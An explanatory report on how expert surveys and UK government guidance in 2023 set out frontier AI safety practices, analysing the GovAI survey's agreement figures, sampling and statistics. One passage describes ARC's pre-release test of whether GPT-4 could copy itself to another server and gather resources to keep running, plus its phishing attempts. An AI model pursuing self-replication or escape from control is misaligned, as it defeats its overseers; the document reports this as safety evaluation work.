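# Expert surveys and government guidance on frontier AI safety practices in 2023, and how much agreement they reflected

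## How testing AI models came to be written into lists of good practice

Frontier AI safety practices are the steps a company takes, before and after release, to find out what harm its most capable AI models could do and to limit that harm. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide to a conference the UK hosted that November, uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Some of the companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. These companies are therefore called "AGI companies" or "AGI labs".

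During 2023, researchers and officials turned a loose set of ideas about testing AI models into written lists. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, surveyed 51 experts in the spring, and two of its researchers published a review of risk assessment techniques in July. The UK government published a catalogue of safety processes in October.

### The position in spring 2023

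OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, in March 2023, when public interest was already high. The company's chatbot, ChatGPT, had drawn over 100 million users within two months of launch, as Mökander, Schuett and colleagues noted in *Auditing large language models* (2023). Politicians were paying attention too. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris invited the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House, and on 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate for almost three hours.

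Companies were already doing some testing before release on their own initiative. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside experts to probe it, more than 50 in all. It also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit with a team that tested models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic also gave ARC early access to its model Claude, which came out on the same day as GPT-4. ARC published its account of the two tests on 17 March 2023, according to the research page of METR, the organisation its testing team later became.

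In their report on the GovAI survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote that best practices "have not yet emerged". They found only patchy information about the companies. Red teaming (adversarial testing, explained below) was common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and all three were working on tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had announced plans to commission outside audits, but Schuett and colleagues found no similar statement from the other two. They also found no public information on whether companies assessed a model's risks before starting to train it.

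Several groups were drafting rules at the time. The Partnership on AI had begun a dialogue on shared safety protocols for large models, The Future Society wanted an industry code of conduct, and European legislators were arguing over what the EU's AI Act should require of general-purpose systems. ARC was working on its own standard. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from June 2023, Barnes said her team there was still deciding how to set the threshold above which a model would count as too dangerous.

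### Four ways to examine a model

Risk assessment is the broadest practice on the lists. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, take their definition from ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that divides the work into identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. Suppose a company is about to release a model that writes computer code. Identification means noticing that criminals could use it to write malicious software. Analysis means working out how that might happen, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Evaluation means deciding whether to accept the risk or reduce it first, for example by restricting access. The resulting judgement can rest on many kinds of evidence, including expert forecasts and experience with earlier models. When a company does all this before release, the process is called a pre-deployment risk assessment.

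One source of evidence is a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do things that could cause serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine capabilities worth testing for, including cyberattacks, deception and helping to acquire weapons. The paper distinguishes what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, and a model's inclinations need different tests.

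ARC, for example, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to another computer and gather the resources to keep running. In one kind of task, the testers told a model to take a credit card and set up a server running a copy of itself. They described the available tools, watched where the model failed, and considered whether slightly different tools would have let it succeed. GPT-4 had no good way to use the internet, so a person clicked on links at its instruction. On phishing, where a fraudster lures victims to a fake website by email, Barnes reported that the model knew the steps but took them in the wrong order, writing the email before it had built the site. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own. This left some uncertainty, since ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks), so the testers sometimes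 corrected its mistakes by hand to estimate how a better-prepared version would do.

A red team tries to make a model fail or to misuse it, as an attacker would. OpenAI's outside experts did this with early versions of GPT-4, in fields that included chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risks. OpenAI found that an early version could help a user plan an attack or find websites selling illegal goods, and it trained the release version to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023) distinguishes red teaming from evaluations such as benchmarks, which can give numbers that others can easily reproduce. Red teamers instead look at the system as an adversary would, so what they find depends a good deal on who they are. OpenAI acknowledged that its testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that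 how it chose them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

The term "red teaming" is also used loosely. In information security, a red team tests an organisation's defences, and Koessler and Schuett think "boundary or stress testing" would be a better name for attempts to make a model produce harmful output.

Mökander and colleagues define an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering and weighing evidence about an organisation or system and reporting the result to those concerned. In a third-party model audit, for example, a company could give a finished but unreleased model to an outside firm. The firm would check, against criteria fixed beforehand, whether the model gives usable help with building a weapon, and report its verdict to the company's board or to a regulator. It might well use capability evaluations and red teaming to reach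 that verdict. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish this from giving outside researchers access to a model, because an auditor's findings are meant to inform a decision about release or training. They cite ARC's work under the heading of external audit, but call the supply of auditors "under-developed".

The practices overlap. ARC's test of GPT-4, for example, was a dangerous capability evaluation that outsiders carried out before release, and OpenAI could use the result in its own risk assessment. Someone who approves of evaluations, red teaming and audits could be thinking of three separate exercises or of something closer to one.

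### From company practice to law

Schuett and colleagues offer a simple model of how such practices become law. Different companies experiment with ways of governing themselves, and best practices emerge. Standards bodies draw on those practices, and legislators then write the standards into law. Schuett and colleagues meant their survey mainly to help best practices emerge. They added that the steps often run in parallel, as they did in 2023, when the EU was already negotiating a law while, according to Mökander and colleagues, companies and policymakers had "only started experimenting".

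All three 2023 documents belong to the stage at which best practices emerge, though they had different starting points. The GovAI team collected practices that companies already followed or planned, along with proposals from the literature and from colleagues, and asked experts whether all AGI companies should adopt them. Koessler and Schuett worked backwards through the model, starting with a standard on risk assessment techniques. They added methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and suggested how AGI companies could use them.

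The UK government's catalogue offered a "potential menu" of processes for a very small number of companies. It was not a law or a technical standard, and officials wrote that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". They had gathered processes that some companies already followed and others that academics and civil society groups were still considering. The catalogue appeared alongside the companies' own safety policies, which the Technology Secretary had requested a month earlier, according to the UK Government's press release of the same day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

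| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March | ARC publishes its account of testing GPT-4 and Claude |
| 26 April to 8 May | GovAI runs its expert survey |
| 11 May | GovAI releases the survey paper |
| July | Koessler and Schuett publish their review of risk assessment techniques |
| September | The UK Technology Secretary asks leading AI companies for their safety policies |
| 27 October | The companies publish their policies and the UK government publishes its catalogue |
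| 1 and 2 November | The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |

The four-step model does not explain how to tell which of the companies' experiments should count as best practice. In aviation, decades of accident records help settle such questions. Language models had no comparable record, and Mökander and colleagues noted that empirical research had yet to establish whether the proposed governance mechanisms were effective or even feasible. Judgments about best practice therefore relied heavily on expert opinion, which makes it important to know what the experts agreed on.

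### What it can mean to agree

A person might mean at least four things by agreeing with the GovAI survey's statement that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models."

The least demanding form of agreement is approving the sentence. Of the survey respondents who answered this item, 98% ticked "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree".

People who agree with a statement may still disagree about what it requires. One supporter of audits might picture a week's access through the ordinary customer interface, while another might picture several months with a version stripped of its safeguards and a right to publish the results. They may also disagree about which models are "powerful", or whether a bad result should block the release. Schuett and colleagues deliberately used abstract wording that left the "why", "how" and "when" open, and they suspected that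 this raised the level of agreement. They noted that some respondents may have taken a statement to apply immediately, and others only as AGI comes near.

Developers also have to accept the commercial cost of an audit. It takes time, during which a competitor may release its own model, and it may reveal something that makes release unwise. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to avoid firm promises to customers or investors about a release date, so that they can still change course. Most commercial firms would lose something by following that advice. At a workshop GovAI held on 5 May for the experts it had invited to take the survey, participants raised several similar obstacles. Companies might trade profit for safety only if their rivals did too, each might fear that a less responsible developer would get ahead of it, and a record of known risks could become evidence in a lawsuit.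 The survey statements did not require respondents to weigh any of these obstacles.

Finally, a company can *act on the statement* by commissioning the audit, giving the auditors what they need and taking the result into account. The people who answered the GovAI survey did not represent their employers, so even unanimous approval among a company's staff would not have committed the company to anything. Schuett and colleagues could not always tell how far individual companies already followed the practices, but thought it unlikely that the companies followed each one sufficiently.

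One of these kinds of agreement can exist without the others. Two companies might have the same idea of a proper audit and both decline to pay for one. A third might commission audits because the law requires them, though its managers see little point in them. How much agreement lay behind the 2023 lists is therefore four separate questions, which need different evidence. Answers to general statements can show whether people approve of a practice, but more specific questions are needed to show whether they mean the same thing by it. The best evidence of what people would give up for safety comes from choices between safety and something else they want, and the companies' own conduct shows whether they act.

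## The survey of 51 experts in spring 2023

In the GovAI survey, Schuett and colleagues asked 51 people how far they agreed with each of 50 short statements about what AGI companies should do.

### How the survey worked

Schuett and colleagues used purposive sampling, choosing respondents for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance. The results reflect the views of these respondents and so depend heavily on who was chosen, whereas a random sample of AI researchers would have given some idea of what the profession as a whole thought.

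The team drew up its list of experts in four steps. It first chose the sectors: AGI companies, academia, civil society, and a mixed group that included government, consulting firms and other technology companies. It then chose organisations within each sector and experts within each organisation, and finally added individuals who worked at none of those organisations. The team judged expertise by people's publications and posts, but also considered who was likely to be available and willing to take part.

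Fifty-one of the 92 people invited responded, a rate of 55.4%, which is high for a survey of AI experts. Thirty-three of them allowed the team to publish their names, among them Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton of Anthropic. Nearly half of the respondents worked at AGI companies, and on average this group agreed with the statements somewhat more than academics and people from civil society did.

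The form opened with definitions of "AGI", "AGI labs" and "AGI safety and governance practices", the last of which covered internal policies, processes and organisational structures meant to reduce risk. For each statement, respondents chose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or ticked "I don't know". They had to answer 30 statements and could skip the other 20. Between 36 and 39 people answered each optional statement, for a total of 2,285 ratings across all 50 statements. The team collected names in a separate form to keep the answers anonymous.

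The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. Someone who rated all 50 statements in that time spent at most about 13 seconds on each, since the form also had other questions. That is enough time to react to an idea but hardly enough to work out what it would cost or how a company would carry it out.

### Where the statements came from

Some statements described things AGI companies already did. Schuett and colleagues cited two examples of pre-deployment risk assessment that had little in common.

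One was OpenAI's handling of its language models. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), eight OpenAI staff explained that the company analysed risks before release with safety evaluations and red teaming, started with a small group of users and then monitored how people used the model. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious software, but it stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The assessment before release had missed much of this misuse, which is an argument for the monitoring after release that other statements in the survey covered.

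The other example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. According to *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), the company consulted more than 30 specialists in fields such as biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. DeepMind had begun cautiously, but these discussions persuaded it that AlphaFold would not make causing harm with proteins meaningfully easier. An internal review committee then endorsed a plan to publish the code and the predicted structures for anyone to use.

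"Pre-deployment risk assessment" could mean running tests on a general-purpose language model or having a long round of conversations about a specialised scientific tool. Respondents who agreed with the statement could have had either in mind.

The statement on dangerous capability evaluations drew on ARC's test of GPT-4. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI treated that test as provisional, partly because ARC had not yet examined the final version of the model.

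Other statements described plans. The one on third-party model audits came from *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which OpenAI had written earlier in 2023 that efforts like its own should "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems", and promised more detail later in the year. OpenAI added that independent review before *training* a new system might become important at some point.

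Other practices came from the academic literature, including reporting safety incidents and third-party audits of a company's governance. Mökander and colleagues had proposed auditing at three levels: the company's governance, the model and the applications built on it. They argued that these audits give effective assurance only when someone coordinates them. The GovAI survey had statements on governance and model audits but none on application audits.

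The remaining statements came from discussions with experts and colleagues. The mix of sources broadened the survey, but it also meant that company staff were partly judging their own employers' practices. One reviewer raised this problem in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*.

### What almost everyone supported

A statement's agreement rate is the share of its respondents who chose "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree". The average across the 50 statements was 85.2%. A majority agreed with 49 of the statements, and a majority strongly agreed with 28. Respondents disagreed in only 103 of the 2,285 ratings (4.5%). In *New Survey*, a summary posted on 5 June, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote of "overwhelming support" for many of the practices.

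The table shows how many people chose each answer for the five statements with the highest average scores and the six with the lowest.

| Practice | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know | Agreement rate | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 47 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 1.90 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 44 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 98.0% | 1.88 |
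| Third-party model audits | 43 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 98.0% | 1.80 |
| Safety restrictions | 42 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 1.80 |
| Red teaming | 42 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 98.0% | 1.76 |
| Treat internal deployment like external | 10 | 18 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 77.8% | 0.97 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 13 | 24 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 72.5% | 0.90 |
| Notify affected parties | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 55.6% | 0.89 |
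| Inter-lab scrutiny | 7 | 16 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Avoid capability jumps | 8 | 13 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 56.8% | 0.64 |
| Notify other labs | 4 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 42.1% | 0.44 |

For each of the top five statements, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed. The remaining response was neutral on risk assessment, "I don't know" on capability evaluations, mild disagreement on audits and strong disagreement on red teaming. Fifty respondents also agreed with each of two other statements, though slightly fewer agreed strongly. These were that companies should monitor how people use their systems and that they should review their research for potential harms before publishing it.

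The leading statements were worded broadly. One was that companies should "take extensive measures to identify, analyze, and evaluate risks from powerful models" before release. Another was that they should "run evaluations to assess their models' dangerous capabilities", with misuse, manipulation and power-seeking as examples. A third was that they should "commission external red teams before deploying powerful models". The statement on audits was the same except that it replaced "external red teams" with "third-party model audits", so respondents had no definition to help them distinguish the two. The fifth called for "appropriate safety restrictions" after release, such as limits on who could use a model or whether it could reach the internet.

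Support was also high for a statement about what companies should do after a bad result, which these five statements did not cover. Of the 51 people surveyed, 47 agreed and 2 disagreed that companies should "pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Schuett and colleagues still regarded two questions as open: what exactly a company should do when it finds a dangerous capability, and whether several companies could feasibly pause together.

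Of the 51 respondents, 48 wanted a risk assessment before a company trains a powerful model, and 36 of the 37 who answered an optional statement wanted companies to keep testing for dangerous capabilities after release.

### Two ways of counting agreement

Besides the agreement rate, Schuett and colleagues reported a mean score for each statement, counting "strongly agree" as 2, "somewhat agree" as 1, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0, "somewhat disagree" as −1 and "strongly disagree" as −2. The mean across all 50 statements was 1.39, a little under halfway from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree".

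For third-party model audits, 43 people agreed strongly, 7 agreed somewhat and 1 disagreed somewhat:

(43 × 2 + 7 × 1 + 1 × −1) ÷ 51 = 92 ÷ 51 = 1.80

The calculation for notifying other labs has a complication. Thirty-eight people answered this optional statement, but six of them ticked "I don't know", which has no score. The mean therefore covers the other 32, of whom 4 agreed strongly, 12 agreed somewhat, 11 were neutral, 4 disagreed somewhat and 1 disagreed strongly:

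(4 × 2 + 12 × 1 + 11 × 0 + 4 × −1 + 1 × −2) ÷ 32 = 14 ÷ 32 = 0.44

The agreement rate includes "I don't know" answers in the denominator, so the 16 people who agreed make up 42.1% of all 38. This was the only statement without majority support. Excluding the "I don't know" answers would have raised agreement to 16 of 32, still just short of a majority. But three times as many people agreed with the statement as disagreed.

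The difference between the two measures matters most where many respondents were unsure. The clearest case is enterprise risk management, which means managing all of an organisation's risks within one framework. Its agreement rate was only 56.9%, but 13 of the 51 respondents answered "I don't know". Of the 38 who gave an opinion, 29 (76%) agreed. Schuett and colleagues concluded that they should have explained the term better, because many respondents did not know what it meant.

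The statement on enterprise risk management gave ISO 31000 as an example of a suitable framework, and the survey's most popular statement included that standard's three steps of risk assessment. Nearly everyone approved of the steps when they were listed, but little more than half approved of adopting a framework like ISO 31000. Some respondents may have had reasons beyond unfamiliarity, since adopting a whole framework is a bigger undertaking.

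### Where support thinned out

Respondents agreed more strongly with restricting powerful models in general than with any particular way of doing it. Safety restrictions had a mean score of 1.80, compared with 1.33 for releasing models in stages, starting with a few users. The mean was 1.25 for not open-sourcing powerful models (publishing them for anyone to download and run) unless the company could show that this was safe. Offering access only through an application programming interface, which lets customers use a model without getting a copy of it, scored 1.19, and under that statement companies would only have to "strongly consider" the practice. Schuett and colleagues suspected that these statements were too general, since the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances.

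Statements about how a company should organise itself also ranked lower. They included a board committee on risk (1.39), a chief risk officer (1.38) and an internal audit team reporting directly to the board (1.29). These are standard in some other industries, but Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that AGI companies had any of them. By contrast, 45 of 51 respondents agreed that a company's information security should grow with the capabilities of its models until it matched or exceeded that of intelligence agencies, which is a very demanding goal.

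Several practices that would limit a company's freedom to compete ranked at the very bottom. One was "avoid capabilities jumps", which meant that companies should not release models "much more capable than any existing models". A company that made a breakthrough would have to hold it back, perhaps until its rivals caught up. Six of the 37 people who answered disagreed, the highest share for any statement. Another was inter-lab scrutiny, which would mean letting researchers from rival companies examine a powerful model before release. Six of 39 people disagreed, and seven did not know.

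The experts supported some forms of cooperation between rivals. Forty-nine of 51 agreed that companies should report accidents and near misses to governments and to other AGI labs, and nobody opposed sharing information about security threats. They were much less supportive of telling rivals about upcoming releases. Schuett and colleagues suggested that some may have thought this impractical. If so, it might be more feasible than they believed: GPT-4 and Claude had come out on the same day. The team thought this was unlikely to be a coincidence but acknowledged that it could be.

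Notifying a government before release had more support, with 37 of 51 respondents in favour, but only 13 agreed strongly. The statement referred to "appropriate state actors" without naming any. A similar statement, on registering large training runs with a state actor, had a mean of 1.06, and Schuett and colleagues guessed that respondents were unsure which body would be suitable. Of the 36 who answered the statement on warning the people a model would harm, 8 did not know whether they agreed. It is hard to see how a company could identify those people in advance for a model with millions of possible uses.

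The statement on internal deployment concerned a company's own use of its models, for instance to write code. Such use can begin long before a model's release. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Twenty-eight of 36 people agreed that companies should treat internal use much like a release and assess the risks first. Only 10 of them agreed strongly, while 47 of 51 strongly agreed with risk assessment before deployment in general.

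The statement with the lowest mean, on notifying other labs, divided respondents less sharply than two statements with higher means. Its largest groups were the mildly favourable and the neutral, and it had fewer opponents than either of the other two. One of these said companies should show that open-sourcing a model is safe before doing it; 29 people strongly agreed and 7 disagreed. The other said a significant update should be treated like a new model, with a fresh risk assessment; 23 strongly agreed and 7 disagreed.

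Schuett and colleagues also looked for camps among the respondents, using an algorithm that groups people by how similar their answers, sector and gender are. The best solution had four groups, but they were poorly separated. This could mean that there were no real camps, or that the sample was too small to reveal them.

### What the list left out

Respondents wrote in another 50 practices they thought were missing. Schuett and colleagues reworded each suggestion so that nobody could recognise its author.

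Two respondents proposed an internal review board, and two proposed a "merge and assist" clause. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Several respondents also raised the balance between profit and benefit to society. One wanted boards of directors with a mandate to put society above shareholder value, and another wanted companies to protect themselves against lawsuits for doing so.

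Some of the suggestions would have made the statements on evaluation more definite. Under these, companies would test models *during* training and be ready to stop a run that looked dangerous. They would also set "red lines" in advance, track how far their models could automate AI research, and publicly predict how often harmful incidents would occur. Other suggestions covered different topics, including protecting whistleblowers, disclosing the sources of training data, and holding citizens' assemblies on how much risk is acceptable. One respondent wanted companies to limit the harms that could arise if AI systems turned out to be sentient.

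Some of the 50 suggestions were variations on statements already in the survey, and two, both calling for realistic models of catastrophic risk, were almost identical. Still, Schuett and colleagues counted only two practices that more than one person had suggested, the review board and the merge-and-assist clause. The experts agreed much more on the practices they were shown than on what to add. Schuett and colleagues took the suggestions as a sign that the 50 practices in their survey would not be enough for good governance.

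### The workshop of 5 May

The one-hour workshop took place online, three days before the survey closed. Twenty-one of the invited experts attended, along with the survey's seven authors. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it. The organisers reminded everyone to complete the survey, so some people may have answered it after hearing the discussion.

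The organisers asked what was blocking the creation of best practices. One participant suggested separating the difficulty of working out what best practice is from the difficulty of getting companies to adopt it.

Participants named a lack of suitable criteria for model audits and dangerous capability evaluations. This is a serious gap because, without agreed criteria, two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and a company could choose the one it preferred. All but one respondent wanted audits before release, and all but one wanted dangerous capability evaluations. Experts can consistently want a test before anyone knows how to grade it, but a good part of what they endorsed in May 2023 still had to be invented.

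Participants also pointed to the lack of agreed definitions of "AGI" and "general-purpose AI", and to disagreement about when AGI might arrive. The field was moving fast, but practices take time to refine through repeated use. Many existing initiatives did not address problems specific to AGI companies. AI's effects on the economy and national security were also uncertain.

The obstacles to adoption mostly concerned incentives, such as racing between companies and the fear of lawsuits. Participants also named antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors and is directly relevant to some of the least popular statements. If the leading companies told one another about upcoming releases, or agreed to avoid large jumps in capability, a competition authority might question whether their aim was to protect the public or to limit competition.

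In discussing what research was needed, participants asked how to set thresholds, for example for the computing power used in a large training run, and how to adjust them over time. They wanted a test of alignment that an AI system could fail, where alignment means that the system reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. They also asked how outsiders could examine a model without exposing sensitive information, how companies could monitor use without invading privacy, and what AI auditors could learn from other industries.

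Participants proposed a detailed study of what AGI companies were already doing, so that others could compare their practices and find the gaps. They also suggested research into an ideal system card, the document in which a developer describes a system and its testing. Enforcement was a central theme. Some participants wanted a third party to check whether companies followed the practices once these existed, partly because an outsider could voice concerns more freely. Others wanted more outside pressure, through binding regulation or greater public awareness.

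## What the survey's near-unanimity can and cannot show

AGI safety and governance was a small field in 2023. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people, who they believed included many of its leading experts, and 51 replied. Those 51 may well have been a substantial part of the field, though they would be far too few for a poll of voters. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and posted the questionnaire, code and answers online. It withheld respondents' sector and gender, which could reveal who had said what in such a small group. Outsiders can therefore recount the 98% agreement on audits but cannot rerun the comparisons between company staff and everyone else.

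Respondents do not seem to have agreed merely out of habit. Every statement proposed a step that companies should take, so a tendency to agree with survey statements would have raised all 50 scores. This may have happened to some extent, but the average scores ranged from 0.44 to 1.90, and habit alone would not produce that spread.

### The case for abstract statements

Schuett and colleagues defended their abstract wording by calling the high level of agreement "a feature, not a bug". They argued that once it is clear which practices have broad support, others can work out the details and turn the practices into standards or law. This argument has some merit. Few people would spend months designing an audit if most experts saw no value in audits, and no single survey could have settled the details of 50 practices.

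Some early readers online also valued the paper for making the agreement common knowledge. An employee who privately favours outside audits may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would find the idea eccentric. After May 2023 she could point to a published figure and a list of 33 names. This benefit doesn't depend on the details of an audit, and it could be real even if the 98% figure somewhat overstated support across the field.

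Experts who support a general idea may disagree about a specific version of it. Suppose three experts want audits, but the first only if the findings stay confidential, the second only if the auditors may publish them, and the third only if the auditors can block a release. All three would agree with the survey's statement, but only the first would support confidential audits that leave the release decision to the company.

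The survey has a small example of how naming specifics can affect the answers. Thirty-eight of 39 respondents agreed that companies should have a plan for responding to security incidents such as cyberattacks. Only 40 of 51 agreed that companies should comply with information security standards, a statement that named two standards as examples. Seven people did not know, and three strongly disagreed. Schuett and colleagues thought the examples might have been too specific. But rules based on these practices would have to be at least that specific, so the lower figure may better indicate how much support such rules would get.

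### Who answered

Twenty-five of the 51 respondents said they worked at an AGI lab, which is 49%. Schuett and colleagues give the share as 43.9%, because respondents could tick more than one sector and the team divided by the number of ticks:

25 ÷ 57 sector choices = 43.9%

25 ÷ 51 people = 49.0%

Respondents ticked 57 affiliations in total, of which 13 were in academia and another 13 were in think tanks and nonprofits combined. Nobody ticked "government", although the team's plan for choosing experts included it. This matters for the statements on notifying a state actor before release and registering large training runs with one, because no respondent could say from a current government job whether any public body could use such information.

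Of the 33 named respondents, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. None gave OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta as an employer. The other 18 respondents were anonymous. About 13 of them must have been company staff, so OpenAI employees may have taken part. But nobody outside the team can tell whether the views of "AGI labs" in this survey were mostly those of one lab.

Several of the named respondents had helped to develop the practices they were rating. Hannah Rose Kirk of Oxford had co-written the proposal for governance audits with Schuett and two others. Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had written the document that Schuett and colleagues cite as evidence that the company was working on dangerous capability evaluations. The team wanted such respondents because they know the practices well, but they are also unlikely to oppose their own proposals.

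Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that their list of experts was probably biased towards people they already knew, that it probably left out some leading experts, and that those who replied might differ from those who didn't. They suggested that future surveys include less well-known researchers and people from safety engineering, organisation studies, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power. People from those industries would have been especially useful on audits and risk assessment, since many have seen such procedures work or fail.

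### The 41 people who did not reply

The team sent a reminder and then further emails in the last three days, but 41 of the 92 people it invited never answered. Their views are unknown, though simple arithmetic puts limits on how much they could matter. Fifty people agreed with the statement on third-party model audits. If every one of the 41 would have withheld agreement, support among all those invited would have been

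50 ÷ 92 = 54%

and if every one of them would have agreed, it would have been

(50 + 41) ÷ 92 = 99%

The range is wide, but even its lower end is a majority. The same holds for 16 of the 30 statements that respondents had to answer, including the one on pausing development when a company finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities (47 of the 92 invited experts, or 51%). Most of the invited experts therefore supported these practices, which is a more modest finding than near-unanimity but holds whatever the non-respondents thought.

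Less popular statements fail this test. For example, thirty-seven people wanted companies to notify a state actor before release, which puts support between 40% and 85%.

Neither extreme is likely. Some people probably ignored the email because they were busy, and others because they found talk of AGI overblown or did not want to comment on their employer's business. If 70% of the 41 nonrespondents had supported audits, the figure for all 92 would have been about 86%, which is still very high but not near-unanimous.

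These limits apply only to the people on the list. An expert whom the team did not know, or did not consider an expert on AGI, could not affect the result.

### Why a confidence interval does not help

Schuett and colleagues published a 95% confidence interval for the average score of each statement. For pre-deployment risk assessment, the average was 1.90 and the standard error 0.05, so the interval is roughly

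1.90 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or 1.80 to 2.00

An interval like this normally measures how much a sample's average is likely to differ from the population's by chance. If researchers draw 51 names at random from a large population, they can calculate the typical size of that difference. NORC, a US survey research organisation, explains that this works because every person in the population has a known chance of selection. Nobody had a known chance of selection in the GovAI survey, because the team picked the names itself.

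The calculation covers only random error, and a larger sample would not remove the error that comes from choosing whom to survey. Suppose 95% of the experts a team knows support audits, but only 60% of the experts it doesn't know. A survey of 500 people from the first group would produce an interval of about 93% to 97%, but if the two groups were equally large, the true figure for the field would be 77.5%.

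Pollsters have argued about this problem for years, mainly over online panels that people join by choice. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) calls it "misleading" to report a margin of sampling error for such a sample (quoted in Langer, 2026). The GovAI respondents were invited experts, not panel volunteers, but AAPOR (2022) also counts people recruited through personal networks as a non-probability sample.

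Guidance from AAPOR (2016) lists four common ways to estimate the precision of a non-probability sample, including resampling (repeatedly drawing new samples from the answers already collected) and even the ordinary formula for a random sample. Researchers can also give more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented. But these methods depend on a model of how people came to be in the sample. OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, describes a person's chance of taking part as "unknown (and unknowable)" and warns that the corrections need strong assumptions. Correcting the GovAI survey this way would be very hard, because there is no register of AGI governance experts to compare the sample with.

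The published intervals show how closely the 51 respondents agreed with one another, but not how closely they resembled the experts who were not asked. The interval for risk assessment is narrow because 47 respondents gave the same answer.

### Company staff and everyone else

One way to check the consensus is to compare staff at the companies that would have to follow the practices with people outside them. Schuett and colleagues published average scores for company staff and for 22 respondents from academia and civil society. These averages exclude four people who worked in other sectors or did not state theirs. The table shows a selection of the averages, with the number of respondents for each in brackets.

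| Practice | Company staff | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 1.96 (25) | 1.82 (22) |
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 (25) | 1.82 (22) |
| Pause if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 (25) | 1.91 (22) |
| Internal audit team reporting to the board | 1.12 (25) | 1.55 (22) |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 (23) | 1.32 (22) |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 (22) | 1.23 (22) |
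| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.38 (24) | 0.90 (21) |
| Board risk committee | 1.61 (18) | 1.08 (12) |
| Inter-lab scrutiny | 1.22 (18) | 0.25 (12) |
| Avoid capability jumps | 0.89 (18) | 0.42 (12) |

The two groups supported the most popular practices almost equally. They differed more on who should have power over a company. Company staff showed less support than the other group for telling a government what they were doing and for stopping work when a test went badly, but much more support for letting researchers from rival companies examine their models.

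For two statements, the published figures give some indication of where the people who disagreed worked. Only two people opposed pausing, and the averages are consistent only if both worked at AGI companies. Six people disagreed with inter-lab scrutiny, but the average and standard error for company staff imply that none of them were among the 18 staff who gave an opinion. The survey did not ask for reasons. One guess is that company staff trusted fellow engineers to understand a model, while outsiders saw a risk that the companies would go easy on one another.

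These differences only partly fit the idea that companies accept scrutiny from their peers and resist it from the state. Company staff were also somewhat more supportive of holding back models far ahead of the competition, which would badly hurt the leading company, and of giving independent researchers access.

The survey also had few respondents. Schuett and colleagues tested each statement for differences between sectors and found none that was statistically significant. They had to set a strict standard because 50 comparisons at the usual 5% level would be expected to produce two or three significant results even if the groups held the same views. The gap between company staff and the other respondents is more than twice its standard error on three statements (pausing, notifying a state actor and inter-lab scrutiny), which is about as many as chance alone could produce.

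The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the sectors agreed. As Schuett and colleagues pointed out, a test comparing 25 people with 22 or fewer can easily miss a real difference of moderate size. The three gaps are therefore best treated as questions for a larger survey.

### A test that counted ratings as people

Schuett and colleagues reported one significant difference between the sectors. Mean agreement across all 50 statements was 1.54 among company staff, 1.36 among people from civil society and 1.16 among academics. In their summary for the public, they wrote that the experts closest to the technology seemed to agree most. The evidence for this is much weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 suggests.

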